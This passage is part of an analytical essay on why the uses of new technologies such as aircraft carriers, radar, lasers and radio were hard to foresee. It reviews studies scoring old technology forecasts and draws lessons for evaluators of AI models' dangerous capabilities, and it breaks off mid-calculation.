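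The Royal Navy didn't control its own aviation either. When Britain created the Royal Air Force in April 1918, the new service absorbed the navy's aircraft and airmen, and the navy regained full control of its carrier aircraft only in 1939. According to an American naval briefing of 1925, quoted by Horwood and Price, the captain of a British carrier had no authority over the flyers aboard. The briefing was not neutral, since the US Navy wrote it to argue against an American air force. Still, divided control did practical harm, because the Royal Air Force had many other things to buy and ordered so few carrier aircraft that manufacturers had little reason to make good ones.

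British carriers also had armoured hangars, which many American ones lacked, on the theory that aircraft should shelter inside during an attack. The armour left less room for aircraft, and a bomb that got through could put the ship out of action for many months. But later in the war, when Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships, British decks generally kept them out, while American carriers suffered severe hangar fires. The British were also the first to direct a carrier's fighters by radar, a use that had not occurred to the American officers planning the *New York*'s radar trials in 1939. According to Hone and colleagues, American observers learned of it aboard British carriers in the winter of 1940–41, and the US Navy tried it the following summer.

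Even with small air groups, Britain made the first successful carrier attack on a battle fleet in harbour. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 slow Swordfish biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto in two waves and put three battleships out of action for the loss of two aircraft. The British had by then been experimenting with torpedo aircraft for more than twenty years. Anchored ships were much easier to hit than ships that were free to turn away, but after Taranto navies knew that aircraft from a carrier within reach could disable battleships in harbour.

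Japan put more emphasis than any other navy on striking with many aircraft at once. Its airmen had learned in the war with China that they needed to mass aircraft to control the air. In April 1941 the Japanese navy combined all three of its carrier divisions into one force, the First Air Fleet. Wildenberg describes the resulting dilemma, which was that carriers sailing together could strike together, but an enemy who found one would find them all. Japan never adopted the American practice of parking aircraft on deck, which limited its carriers to an average of 63 aircraft each. They also carried no scouting squadrons and left most of the searching to a few floatplanes from cruisers.

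On 7 December 1941 six of these carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor in two waves and sank or damaged all eight battleships there. American officers had more reason than most to expect such an attack. A U.S. Navy history records that the *Langley* had staged a mock raid on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning in 1928, and the *Lexington* staged another in 1932. This was an uptake failure, since the Navy had rehearsed the attack but had not prepared the base to resist it.

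Six months later, at the Battle of Midway, the Japanese commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, still hoped to finish off the American fleet with battleships, and he kept his most powerful ones far behind the carriers. American dive bombers caught several of his carriers close together, and Japan lost four.

### Had the US Navy accepted the carrier by 1941?

In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, Jones (2026) thinks the US Navy had only partly recognized what carriers could do before Pearl Harbor. He writes that it still planned around a decisive battle between battleships and treated carriers as useful for scouting, raiding and air cover. Official reports on the mock strikes at Panama and Pearl Harbor focused on what had gone wrong. In 1939 Ernest King, who later commanded the entire Navy during the war, warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

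Friedman is more generous, finding that by the 1930s the officers planning new ships were asking when, rather than whether, aircraft would replace battleships. The United States had only seven large carriers in 1941, but he blames this mostly on limits the Washington Treaty set nearly twenty years earlier. He also defends the officers who still believed in battleships, because in 1939 it wasn't obvious that carrier aircraft could sink a modern one on the open sea. As late as 1944 and 1945, it took large numbers of aircraft from several carriers to sink Japan's two biggest battleships.

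The two historians disagree partly because they are asking different questions. By 1941 American airmen had a well-tested idea of how to fight other carriers, along with suitable aircraft and repairable decks, but the Navy as a whole had not decided that carriers should lead the fleet. In 1930, superiors criticised an admiral for keeping his carriers on the defensive during an exercise, but a decade later senior officers were still arguing about how close carriers should stay to the battleships. Japan's attack left few battleships, which largely settled the argument.

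The Navy had also learned little from the exercises about using many carriers together, perhaps because it had so few and usually set them against each other. In the battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942, American carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, with unreliable control of their fighters, and the Navy lost two of them. It did not have a satisfactory system for operating large groups of carriers until 1943 and 1944. By then its commanders had begun to replace the single big pulse of aircraft with what they called a "continuous flow" over the target.

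### Conditions that helped

American officers discovered much more about carriers before the war than most armies did about tanks. They had some unusual advantages, though they were probably no cleverer than their army counterparts.

According to *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023), American planners had identified Japan as their main rival in the Pacific as early as 1905. A war with Japan meant crossing thousands of miles of ocean past islands full of enemy aircraft, and officers who played through that voyage in war games soon noticed that they had too few aircraft of their own. British officers had fewer chances to notice this because they had no comparable programme of war games.

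The games also gave Orange's players the job of beating Blue's plan. They did not have to behave as Blue hoped, and they had good reason to look for uses of their ships and aircraft that Blue had overlooked. Evaluators of AI models would most need to copy this feature of war games. Mistakes also had few consequences, so a student could lose both of the Navy's best carriers in a game and try something else the following week.

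The college and the fleet then exchanged both results and officers. The staff at Newport revised the rules when real ships and aircraft did better or worse than expected. They allowed two minutes for a landing in 1923 but only half a minute in 1933, largely because of what Reeves's crews had achieved. Reeves went from the tactics department to the *Langley*, and Pratt, a former president of the college, became head of the Navy in 1930. Horwood and Price compare the Royal Air Force's staff college, by contrast, to a monastery, where students absorbed a fixed doctrine and did not worry much about whether the technology could carry it out.

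This arrangement depended on patronage. The college lost most of its influence after Pratt retired in 1933, and the building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers. A treaty also happened to leave the Navy with two enormous hulls, without which Reeves might have had nothing larger than a coal ship to make his case with.

The players were much better at finding new uses for what was in the game than at imagining what wasn't. They saw that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to seize islands and fly patrols from them, but they assumed the patrol aircraft would be flying boats, because these need only a sheltered lagoon. The rules didn't allow for building an airfield quickly. During the war, the Navy's construction battalions turned captured islands into air bases faster than Friedman thinks anyone at Newport had imagined, and ordinary land-based bombers, which performed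 better, took over much of the flying boats' work.

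## What makes the uses of a working technology hard to foresee?

The officers at Newport overlooked the quickly built airfield, and civilians have made similar mistakes about machines that were already running. Rosenberg, the economist who told the doubtful story about the gas turbine committee, collected many of these mistakes in the same paper. He wanted to know why people fail to foresee what an invention will do even after its inventors have shown that it works. Rosenberg thinks a successful invention raises a new set of questions, whereas an earlier economist, Joseph Schumpeter, had encouraged the view that it settles the big questions and leaves the rest to "mere imitators". Rosenberg gives several reasons why the new questions are hard to answer.

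### Poor machines and missing parts

New technologies usually work badly at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, which burn out much as light bulbs do. If each tube lasted 10,000 hours on average, one would fail about every 33 minutes. Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably meet the whole world's needs, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg argues that Watson may well have been right about the market for machines like ENIAC, but didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

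*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives more examples of bad first versions. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message about as long as a couple of tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa has not checked the pattern rigorously, and thinks there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns he describes is mostly wrong. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

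He also finds that progress often speeds up once a first version exists. From 1800 to 1945 the intensity of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. People who judge a technology by its first version may therefore have little time to correct their opinion.

The laser improved quickly, but on its own it was useless for telephone calls. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it because light waves had never been important to communications. To foresee its use in telephones, they would have had to imagine sending its light through glass fibres, and the fibres of the early 1960s weren't good enough to carry calls. Glass fibre was a complement to the laser, as heat-resistant alloys were to the jet engine.

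The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first optical one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry that doesn't discuss optical fibre, though it was published in 1981, only seven years before the optical cable was installed.

Sometimes the missing complement is a different way of organising work. Dynamos made electricity cheap from the early 1880s, but electrified factories produced no significant measured gains in productivity until the 1920s. Electric power gave owners much more freedom to arrange their machines, but to benefit from it they often had to redesign the whole factory and then spend years learning how to run it. Firms with sound buildings had little reason to hurry, so the early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants. The share of American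 factories using electric power rose from about 25 per cent in 1910 to 75 per cent in 1930.

An engineer who tested an electric motor in 1890 could have measured its power accurately without learning any of this. Someone who tested a British radar set in 1937 could likewise have measured its performance accurately without knowing about the telephones and plotting tables that would help direct fighters to the aircraft it detected.

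### Railways for canals and radio for sermons

In the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was unsuitable for digging another canal. Rosenberg repeatedly finds people using a new technology to fill gaps in an old system, because an entirely new system is extremely difficult to picture. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Filling such gaps is sensible at first, because they are known problems that someone will usually pay to solve.

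Naval officers thought about carriers in much the same way when they wanted them as eyes for the battleships. But people may also have reasons to understate what a technology could do. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau, told Congress mainly how aircraft could help the existing fleet, and mentioned raids as a secondary benefit. According to *Incubate Innovation*, a study of naval aviation between the wars, some people think he hid his real hopes to avoid alarming the battleship admirals. If so, his testimony understates what he had foreseen, and other witnesses may also have said less than they expected.

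Uses also turn up in fields that the inventors had no reason to think about. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and people long regarded it only as a pump. After many improvements it drove textile mills and ironworks, then ships and locomotives. Later in the nineteenth century it generated electricity, which had many uses of its own. A mining engineer of the early eighteenth century could have understood the engine completely and still had no particular insight into ocean travel.

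Finally, somebody has to notice a need. Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell radio to shipping companies, navies and newspapers that wanted to send private messages to places no wire could reach. For them, it was a drawback that anybody with a receiver could listen in. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. David Sarnoff, who had little education, imagined music and news in every household, and after the First World War he built a business on the idea at the radio company RCA. He could see that there was money in letting anybody listen without understanding radio better than Marconi did.

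Rosenberg calls the radio case a failure of "societal imagination". The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a reply printed with Rosenberg's paper, objects that people had plenty of imagination but imagined the wrong things. Half a century earlier, many had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, but few had expected everyone to have cheap computers and communications. If Mokyr is right, gathering imaginative people would not be enough to solve the problem. They might well come up with Sarnoff's idea among many others, but somebody would still have to recognise it as the good one.

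### Uncertainty and ignorance

A marine insurer doesn't know which ships will sink next year, but it knows the main ways ships sink and has records of how often they do, so it can set a price. This is ordinary uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes and give each a rough probability.

Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" is a better word for what decision-makers face when they try to foresee the eventual uses of a technology such as the laser or the computer. He means that they have no probability distribution over the outcomes that is even slightly informative. The lawyers at Bell Labs, for example, had never considered the possibility of an optical telephone cable, so they could not have underestimated its probability.

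A use is harder to foresee when it depends on several uncertain developments that affect one another. An unusually far-sighted lawyer in 1960 might have given suitable lasers a 10 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and suitable fibres the same. If the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be 1 per cent. But a good laser gives people a reason to work on fibres, and if either would always bring the other, the chance of both would be 10 per cent. The lawyer's two estimates are compatible with any figure from zero to 10 per cent. Rosenberg concludes that when people don't know how such developments depend on one another, there is little reason to expect that an "optimal" decision exists.

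This is a serious problem for anyone who has to set a risk threshold. Suppose a government will allow a product only if its chance of causing a disaster in any one year is below 1 per cent. Its experts list three ways a disaster could happen and estimate their chances at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, so the chance of a disaster from the listed dangers is at most 0.6 per cent. The product therefore meets the threshold if the chance of a disaster from all the unlisted dangers is below 0.4 per cent, but the experts' work provides no evidence about that chance. If the government approves the product because 0.6 is less than 1, it in effect assumes that the unlisted dangers are negligible. It could leave a larger safety margin, but it would have to choose the size by judgement, because it has no data from which to calculate it.

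Rosenberg recommends that research funders make limited commitments one at a time and support many different approaches. In a 1994 talk, he gave this kind of uncertainty as one reason venture capitalists spread their investments, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. Investors can tolerate the uncertainty because a bad investment loses only the money put into it, while a good one may return many times as much. Someone who approves potentially dangerous products has the opposite problem, because nine harmless products do not make up for a tenth that kills many people.

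Rosenberg's word "ignorance" may be too strong for some technologies. Luc Soete, another economist who replied to him, notes that the next generation of computer chips tends to follow a fairly straightforward path, whereas the search for new drugs involves much more trial and error. Mokyr adds that people can often rule things out even when they can't predict what will happen. Biologists don't know which species will evolve next, but they can be confident that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Engineers who know what a machine cannot do can rule out uses in the same way, though they have to check again whenever somebody improves it.

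### Jaw bones, magnetrons and graphics chips

Mokyr noticed that Rosenberg's cases resemble what biologists call *exaptation*. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982 for traits that evolved to do one job and later did another. For instance, bones that once helped to work the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear.

Technologies can also turn out to have uses beyond the one they were developed for. Engineers developed the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, for use in radar, and it later became the basis of the microwave oven. Medicine has many examples. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, but by the time Rosenberg wrote, they were using them to treat more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. They discovered most of these uses after the drugs were on the market. Even a thorough and honest trial of a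 drug for an irregular heartbeat may not test whether it also helps alcoholics.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI research, where people judge new methods largely by their scores on benchmarks, shared tests that make results easy to compare. They argue that this system undervalues latent potential. A method that scores poorly on today's benchmarks tends to lose funding, students and space at conferences, and it may disappear before the problem it would have solved comes along. They call this loss an "exaptation tax".

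Around 2000, most researchers left neural networks for a rival method, the support vector machine, which appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks won later, when people had more data, better training methods and graphics chips. Those chips were themselves an exaptation, because their makers had designed them to draw moving images quickly. That takes a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, and training a neural network turned out to need the same thing.

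One objection is that nobody can count the ideas that disappeared. The famous examples all eventually succeeded, so they show that good ideas can survive neglect, but not how many didn't. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't identify the lost ideas. They compare protecting unfashionable ideas to protecting species whose value nobody yet knows. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they don't blame benchmarks alone. Their argument makes such losses plausible but doesn't show how large they are.

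Their paper is about how researchers choose which ideas to pursue and does not discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, but its claim that no quantitative evaluation can predict exaptations applies to both. They mostly assert this rather than prove it, but the graphics chips show why it is plausible. A reviewer in 2005 who timed how smoothly a chip drew a game would have learned which chip to buy for games, but not that anyone would want it for speech recognition. The number of simple calculations the chip could do at once would have been a better clue, because it describes what the chip can do without assuming a purpose. Even then, somebody would have had to know that neural networks needed such calculations and think the networks were worth training.

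### Four kinds of error

Radio broadcasting and the optical telephone cable fit the popular idea that people miss a use because it doesn't occur to them. The military cases fit it much less well, because someone had usually described the eventual use years before an armed force was ready for it.

Aircraft carriers are an especially clear example. In September 1917 Admiral David Beatty, who commanded Britain's main fleet, proposed to the Admiralty that torpedo planes attack the German fleet in harbour. According to Hobbs's *An Attack by Torpedo Planes on the High Seas Fleet*, such an attack was only days away when the war ended in November 1918.

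In 1921 Admiral Sims went further than his cautious testimony to Congress and described a battle between a fleet of 16 battleships and four carriers and a fleet of 20 carriers. According to *Fighting Ships of Future*, a newspaper report of his speech from that May, he thought the 20 carriers would defeat the other side's aircraft and then attack its battleships, which would be too slow to catch them. He admitted that this depended on aeroplanes doing what their supporters claimed. The carrier he had in mind would hold 80 aircraft and reach 35 knots, which is close to the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* of six years later.

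The table sorts the cases by the main error in each. Radar appears twice because the US Navy was slow to act on one use and had not thought of another. Other people may have had some of these ideas earlier, so each date shows only that the use was on record by then.

| Main error | Technology and eventual use | Who named the use, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people know the use but doubt that the machine will work well enough | Jet engines, to drive fast aeroplanes | The US Army asked about jet-driven aeroplanes in the early 1920s. Whittle applied to patent his engine in January 1930. |
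| Imagination of use: the people in charge do not think of it | Radar, to steer fighters (US Navy) | The Royal Air Force was rehearsing it by the summer of 1936. |
| Uptake: someone names the use but the institution does not act | Radar, to find ships (US Navy) | Hülsmeyer proposed it for avoiding collisions in 1904, and Taylor for detecting enemy ships in September 1922. |
| Doctrine or organisation: the force has the machine but not the units, methods or training | Tanks, to strike deep behind the front in large numbers | Fuller planned attacks on headquarters in 1918, and Estienne called for an early armoured division in 1922. |
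| Doctrine or organisation | Aircraft carriers, to attack an enemy's main warships | Beatty proposed it against ships in harbour in 1917, and Sims against a fleet at sea in 1921. |

Most of these cases involve more than one error. The French rejection of armoured divisions, for example, was partly a failure of uptake. How to classify carriers is also debatable, since early aircraft were weak and a doubter in 1921 could reasonably have called Sims's battle infeasible. But Sims had the idea, and the US Navy then needed years of practice at launching and landing aircraft and finding the enemy before it could fight such a battle.

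The civilian cases divide in a similar way. Watson's mistake about computers was largely about feasibility, because he judged the market by a machine that filled a room. The physicist and computer pioneer Howard Aiken made a mistake of imagination. As late as 1956, he thought it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving equations also suited a department store's billing. Factories were slow to electrify mostly because of problems of organisation. Japanese firms' success with the home video recorder was partly a matter of feasibility as well as imagination. Rosenberg reports that some American developers also knew about the household market, but the Japanese firms were more confident that they could make the machine cheap enough.

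More imagination would remedy only one of the four errors. It might have led the US Navy to think of steering fighters by radar before it learned of the idea from the British. Persuading the Air Ministry that turbine blades could survive the heat required someone to redo the calculations, as Bramson did in 1935. Taylor had already sent the Navy a good proposal, but he needed someone who was obliged to answer it. France had enough ideas about tanks but too few trained divisions to carry them out.

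Evaluators of AI models can list a harm and still make mistakes that a longer list of threats would not correct. They may wrongly conclude that the model is too weak to cause the harm, or that it will stay too weak after the next improvement. They may report the danger to managers who do nothing about it. They may test one person working alone with the model when the harm would take a well-organised group. Listing more threats could make evaluators more likely to underestimate the model if the same number of testers had to spend less time on each threat.

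## How much can a few famous failures prove?

The jet engine, radar, the tank and the aircraft carrier are well known partly because experts were wrong about them or slow to act. A collection of such cases makes experts look bad whatever their usual record, because it leaves out the technologies they judged correctly. Evaluators of AI models would like to know how often informed people miss an important use, but they can't estimate that from such a collection.

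Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. He leaves out technologies without significant economic consequences. That was reasonable for an economist studying growth, but it excludes every invention that experts correctly dismissed, and hardly anybody quotes those experts.

A list of famous failures contains only a few missed uses, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts miss uses or raise false alarms. The first estimate would require counting all the important uses that emerged and how many of them nobody had foreseen. To estimate false alarms, somebody would also have to count the predicted uses that never emerged.

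### Knowing how it ended

People who know how a story ended find it hard to judge how uncertain the ending looked beforehand, a problem psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between British and Gurkha forces in the early nineteenth century and rate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He gave some readers no ending and told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened. Readers who were given an ending rated it as more likely than the readers without one did, even though most of the endings were false.

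In a 1922 letter to the US Navy, Taylor suggested that destroyers could detect enemy ships by radio. This looks obviously promising to a modern reader who knows about radar, but the officers who received the letter saw a speculative idea that needed tubes nobody could yet make. To find out how obvious it was, someone would have to mix the letter with the Navy's other proposals from that year, including those that led nowhere, and ask people who didn't know the results to pick the most promising. Rosenberg himself warns that it is a "mistaken conceit" to laugh at earlier generations for missing what now seems plain.

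Hindsight can also make correct predictions look more impressive than they were. Readers who know what carriers did in 1942 are likely to remember Sims's 1921 prediction and forget that it was conditional on aeroplanes doing what their supporters claimed.

### Five computers

Perhaps the best-known quotation about failed foresight is that there is a world market for about five computers. Some people attribute it to Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM in 1943, some to his son in the same year, and some to a Watson in 1958. Freakonomics reproduces the *Yale Book of Quotations*' explanation, which comes from an IBM source. At a shareholders' meeting in April 1953, the younger Watson said IBM had taken a paper plan for one machine, the 701, to about 20 organisations that might want it. The company had expected five orders and got 18.

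So the remark began as a report that one product had sold better than expected. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that the journalist Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about the elder Watson, checked about half a dozen famous quotations of this kind and found that only one was genuine.

Although the famous quotation is false, at least one expert in the 1940s did underestimate the demand for computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) quotes Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who thought in 1946 that one machine might well solve all the problems the whole country would give it. Rosenberg's claim about the prevailing view before 1950 therefore has better support than the quotation. His story about the 1940 gas turbine committee is less well supported, because the committee's report was about ships. Stories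 of successful foresight need the same checking, as Liddell Hart's efforts to shape his own reputation show.

Rosenberg wrote that Marconi, the inventor of radio, did not think of it as an instrument for broadcasting. *Did Marconi foresee more than point-to-point radio?* (2004), a post on the patent-law blog IPBiz, raises a different objection, that this confuses what Marconi sold with what he understood. Marconi's sets sent Morse code by electric spark. Reginald Fessenden developed the continuous waves that made it practical to transmit speech and, by the blog's account, used them on Christmas Eve 1906 to send his voice and some music to a fruit company's ships. Marconi at first ridiculed Fessenden's approach, but his company bought a licence to the patents in 1914.

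Marconi knew that many people could hear one message. Amateurs listened in, and ships addressed distress calls to every station in range. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, the US Navy intercepted messages telling a surviving radio operator to keep quiet until *The New York Times* could buy his story. A rival newspaper printed the messages, and a Senate inquiry questioned Marconi about them.

The interception embarrassed Marconi because outsiders had been listening. He knew that radio could reach unintended listeners, but in this case that was a nuisance to him. If the Christmas concert took place, it disproves Rosenberg's broader statement, in a 1995 article, that the idea of addressing a large audience seems never to have occurred to radio's pioneers. Rosenberg's narrower claim, that Marconi did not see broadcasting as a purpose for his invention, holds up fairly well.

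### Uses that people saw coming

Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who built airships in Paris, published a book about them in 1904 in which he named war as their main practical use. Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* lists the military uses he discussed: reconnaissance, destroying submarines, attacking ships, supplying troops and siege operations. Armed forces later used aircraft for all of these, though mostly aeroplanes rather than airships.

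The physicist Leo Szilard's experiments indicated that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. He immediately realised that this might make a bomb possible, and in 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign the letter that led to the American bomb project. In June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, Szilard and several colleagues warned that the United States could not keep the weapon to itself for more than a few years. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The bomb was probably easier to foresee than the use of radar to direct fighters, because almost anyone who learned of an enormous release of energy would think of an explosive, but seeing an echo on a screen would not make them think of the room full of telephones used to direct fighters.

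Some people foresaw even the optical telephone cable, one of Rosenberg's best examples. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints several of them, including cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A light pipe is, roughly, an optical fibre. So within seven years of the first laser, two generalists had suggested the combination that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs missed, though they were probably repeating what specialists were already discussing. Rosenberg's anecdote is good evidence about one legal department, but it does not show that nobody could have foreseen the cable.

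Some inventors foresaw how their inventions would be used but misjudged the consequences. Richard Gatling thought his rapid-firing gun would let one soldier do the work of a hundred, so that armies would shrink and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, wanted to produce a weapon so destructive that it would make war impossible.

### Uses that never came

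Kahn and Wiener also expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and to hibernate for months or years. People who predict many uses will usually predict some that don't happen.

In the 1950s the US Army reorganised itself around such a prediction, expecting tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) to dominate the next war. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes how the Army replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" formations of five battle groups, which would spread out to survive nuclear attack, and changed its supply and command arrangements to match. But tactical nuclear weapons proved politically unusable, the battle groups were too small to keep fighting for long, and their scattered command posts could not direct them well. The transformation took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the tasks it actually had.

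Plummer is arguing against reorganising American forces around AI, and the examples he presents are all defence revolutions that failed, so they are a poor guide to how often such revolutions succeed. The Pentomic case is also less clear than he suggests. The weapons existed, and their use stayed hypothetical partly because no large war broke out in Europe. If one had, the generals might have used them, and the Army's planners might now be seen as farsighted.

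Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, argues more generally that American defence planners often expect too much from new technology in the short run. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that the major engineering problems of missile defence had been solved. The only operational site opened in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, a weapon that fires projectiles using electromagnetism. It cancelled the project in 2021, largely because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

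The airborne laser, a large laser aboard a Boeing 747 for shooting down missiles just after launch, had a different weakness. A former Secretary of the Air Force suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the plan would require a fleet of 747s to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Someone could have found that problem by asking where the aeroplane had to fly, but more thorough testing of the laser would not have revealed it.

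Lin combines these cases with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Early forecasts are mostly about direct applications, and some of those fail because other necessary parts are missing. Indirect uses come later and are harder to foresee. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Almost every American military vehicle and missile now relies on GPS.

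This is a sensible explanation, but Lin's failures are hand-picked too, and he admits that people hear little about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble. Some of the optimists also had money at stake. A programme manager who calls a weapon revolutionary may be asking for a budget rather than making a forecast. The examples show that planners sometimes expect far too much, but not that they do so more often than they expect too little. They also show the danger of overcorrecting, since an evaluator who responded to the story of radar by treating every imagined harm as likely would overrate many technologies, as planners overrated airborne lasers.

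### Scoring old forecasts

A fairer method is to collect old forecasts without first knowing how they turned out, then check each one. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most arguments about long-range forecasting skip this step. Instead, people list successes or glaring failures, depending on whether they think such forecasting works.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in a field did no better at predicting it than other people. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, Wise's success rates ranged from 18 per cent for housing technology to 78 per cent for new materials, with a median of 45 per cent across 18 fields.

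In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. The judges found about 45 per cent right overall, and about 80 per cent right in computers and communication. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also looked at timing. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, measured from the predicted date. A two-year forecast could therefore be wrong by about seven months, and a twenty-year forecast by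 six years.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten senior Army scientists judge 81 predictions about ground warfare around 2020. The predictions came from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel.

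| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | The prediction had come true or was coming true | Less than half |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for the year 2000 | A good enough average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
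| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, at least ten years ahead | The event happened near the predicted date | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for about 2020 | A tested system existed, or was on sale or in use, anywhere in the world | 76% on average, with partial credit |

The accuracy figures for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that range probably comes from which forecasts the researchers collected and how they scored them. Kott and Perconti did not require a system to be in regular service for a forecast to count as correct. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, and some of their 81 statements contradict each other. For example, one source expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none on air or ground vehicles, so one of the two was likely to be counted as correct whatever happened.

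Fye's team and Mullins used the same timing rule but got very different results for long-range technology forecasts. Fye's team excluded forecasts of more than 20 years, which made up most of Mullins's sample. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an extension of the Fye study to 1,055 verified forecasts. Like the original study, the extension found short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

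The rates also don't measure the forecasters' skill, since anyone can score well by predicting that computers will get faster. Open Philanthropy points out that the studies lack a convincing baseline, such as what ordinary educated people would have predicted at the time.

### Do the studies score uses?

Studies of technology forecasts mostly score whether a device or an event arrived. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Kott and Perconti chose to judge technical readiness because nobody can observe how a weapon performs in war unless there is one. They also left out their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many of these were remarkably good.

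By that standard, an officer who predicted in 1920 that navies would have working aircraft carriers by 1940 would have earned full marks, whether he expected the carriers' aircraft to sink battleships or to spot for the battleships' guns. So a forecaster can score well on predicting equipment and still miss what it is for.

Albright's judges came a little closer to scoring predictions about uses, because some of Kahn and Wiener's entries named a purpose, such as the widespread use of computers in business. Wise came closest, finding that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Gatling's hopes for smaller armies fit that pattern. Wise's result gives some reason to expect uses to be harder to predict than machines, although an effect is not quite the same as a use.

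None of the five studies counts what forecasters left out. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their work, and warn that a country could face a catastrophic surprise from a weapon it failed to predict. To count omissions, a researcher needs a list, compiled afterwards, of everything that turned out to matter.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Funk set aside seven as too vague and looked up the sales of the other 33. Only four had markets above $10 billion, mostly as of 2015. He also found eight technologies with markets of that size that the magazine had never named, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. By this measure, the magazine named four of twelve successes, or a third. The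 true share may be lower because Funk did not try to list every success the magazine had missed.

But Funk found the eight by reading the business press, so he chose them knowing they had succeeded. The magazine could also name only ten technologies a year, and sales are a rough measure of importance. When Funk did his scoring, he put natural language processing, the branch of computing behind today's chatbots, among the technologies with only $1 billion to $5 billion in sales. Anyone who repeated the exercise now would probably give the magazine more credit for naming it in 2001.

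### What five failures are worth

How much a few famous failures can prove depends on how they were chosen, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the twentieth century produced 200 important technologies, and let the miss rate be the share of them whose main use experts failed to foresee. A reader who doesn't know the miss rate gives equal chances to 5, 20 and 50 per cent, so her average estimate is 25 per cent. She then reads a book about five genuine misses.

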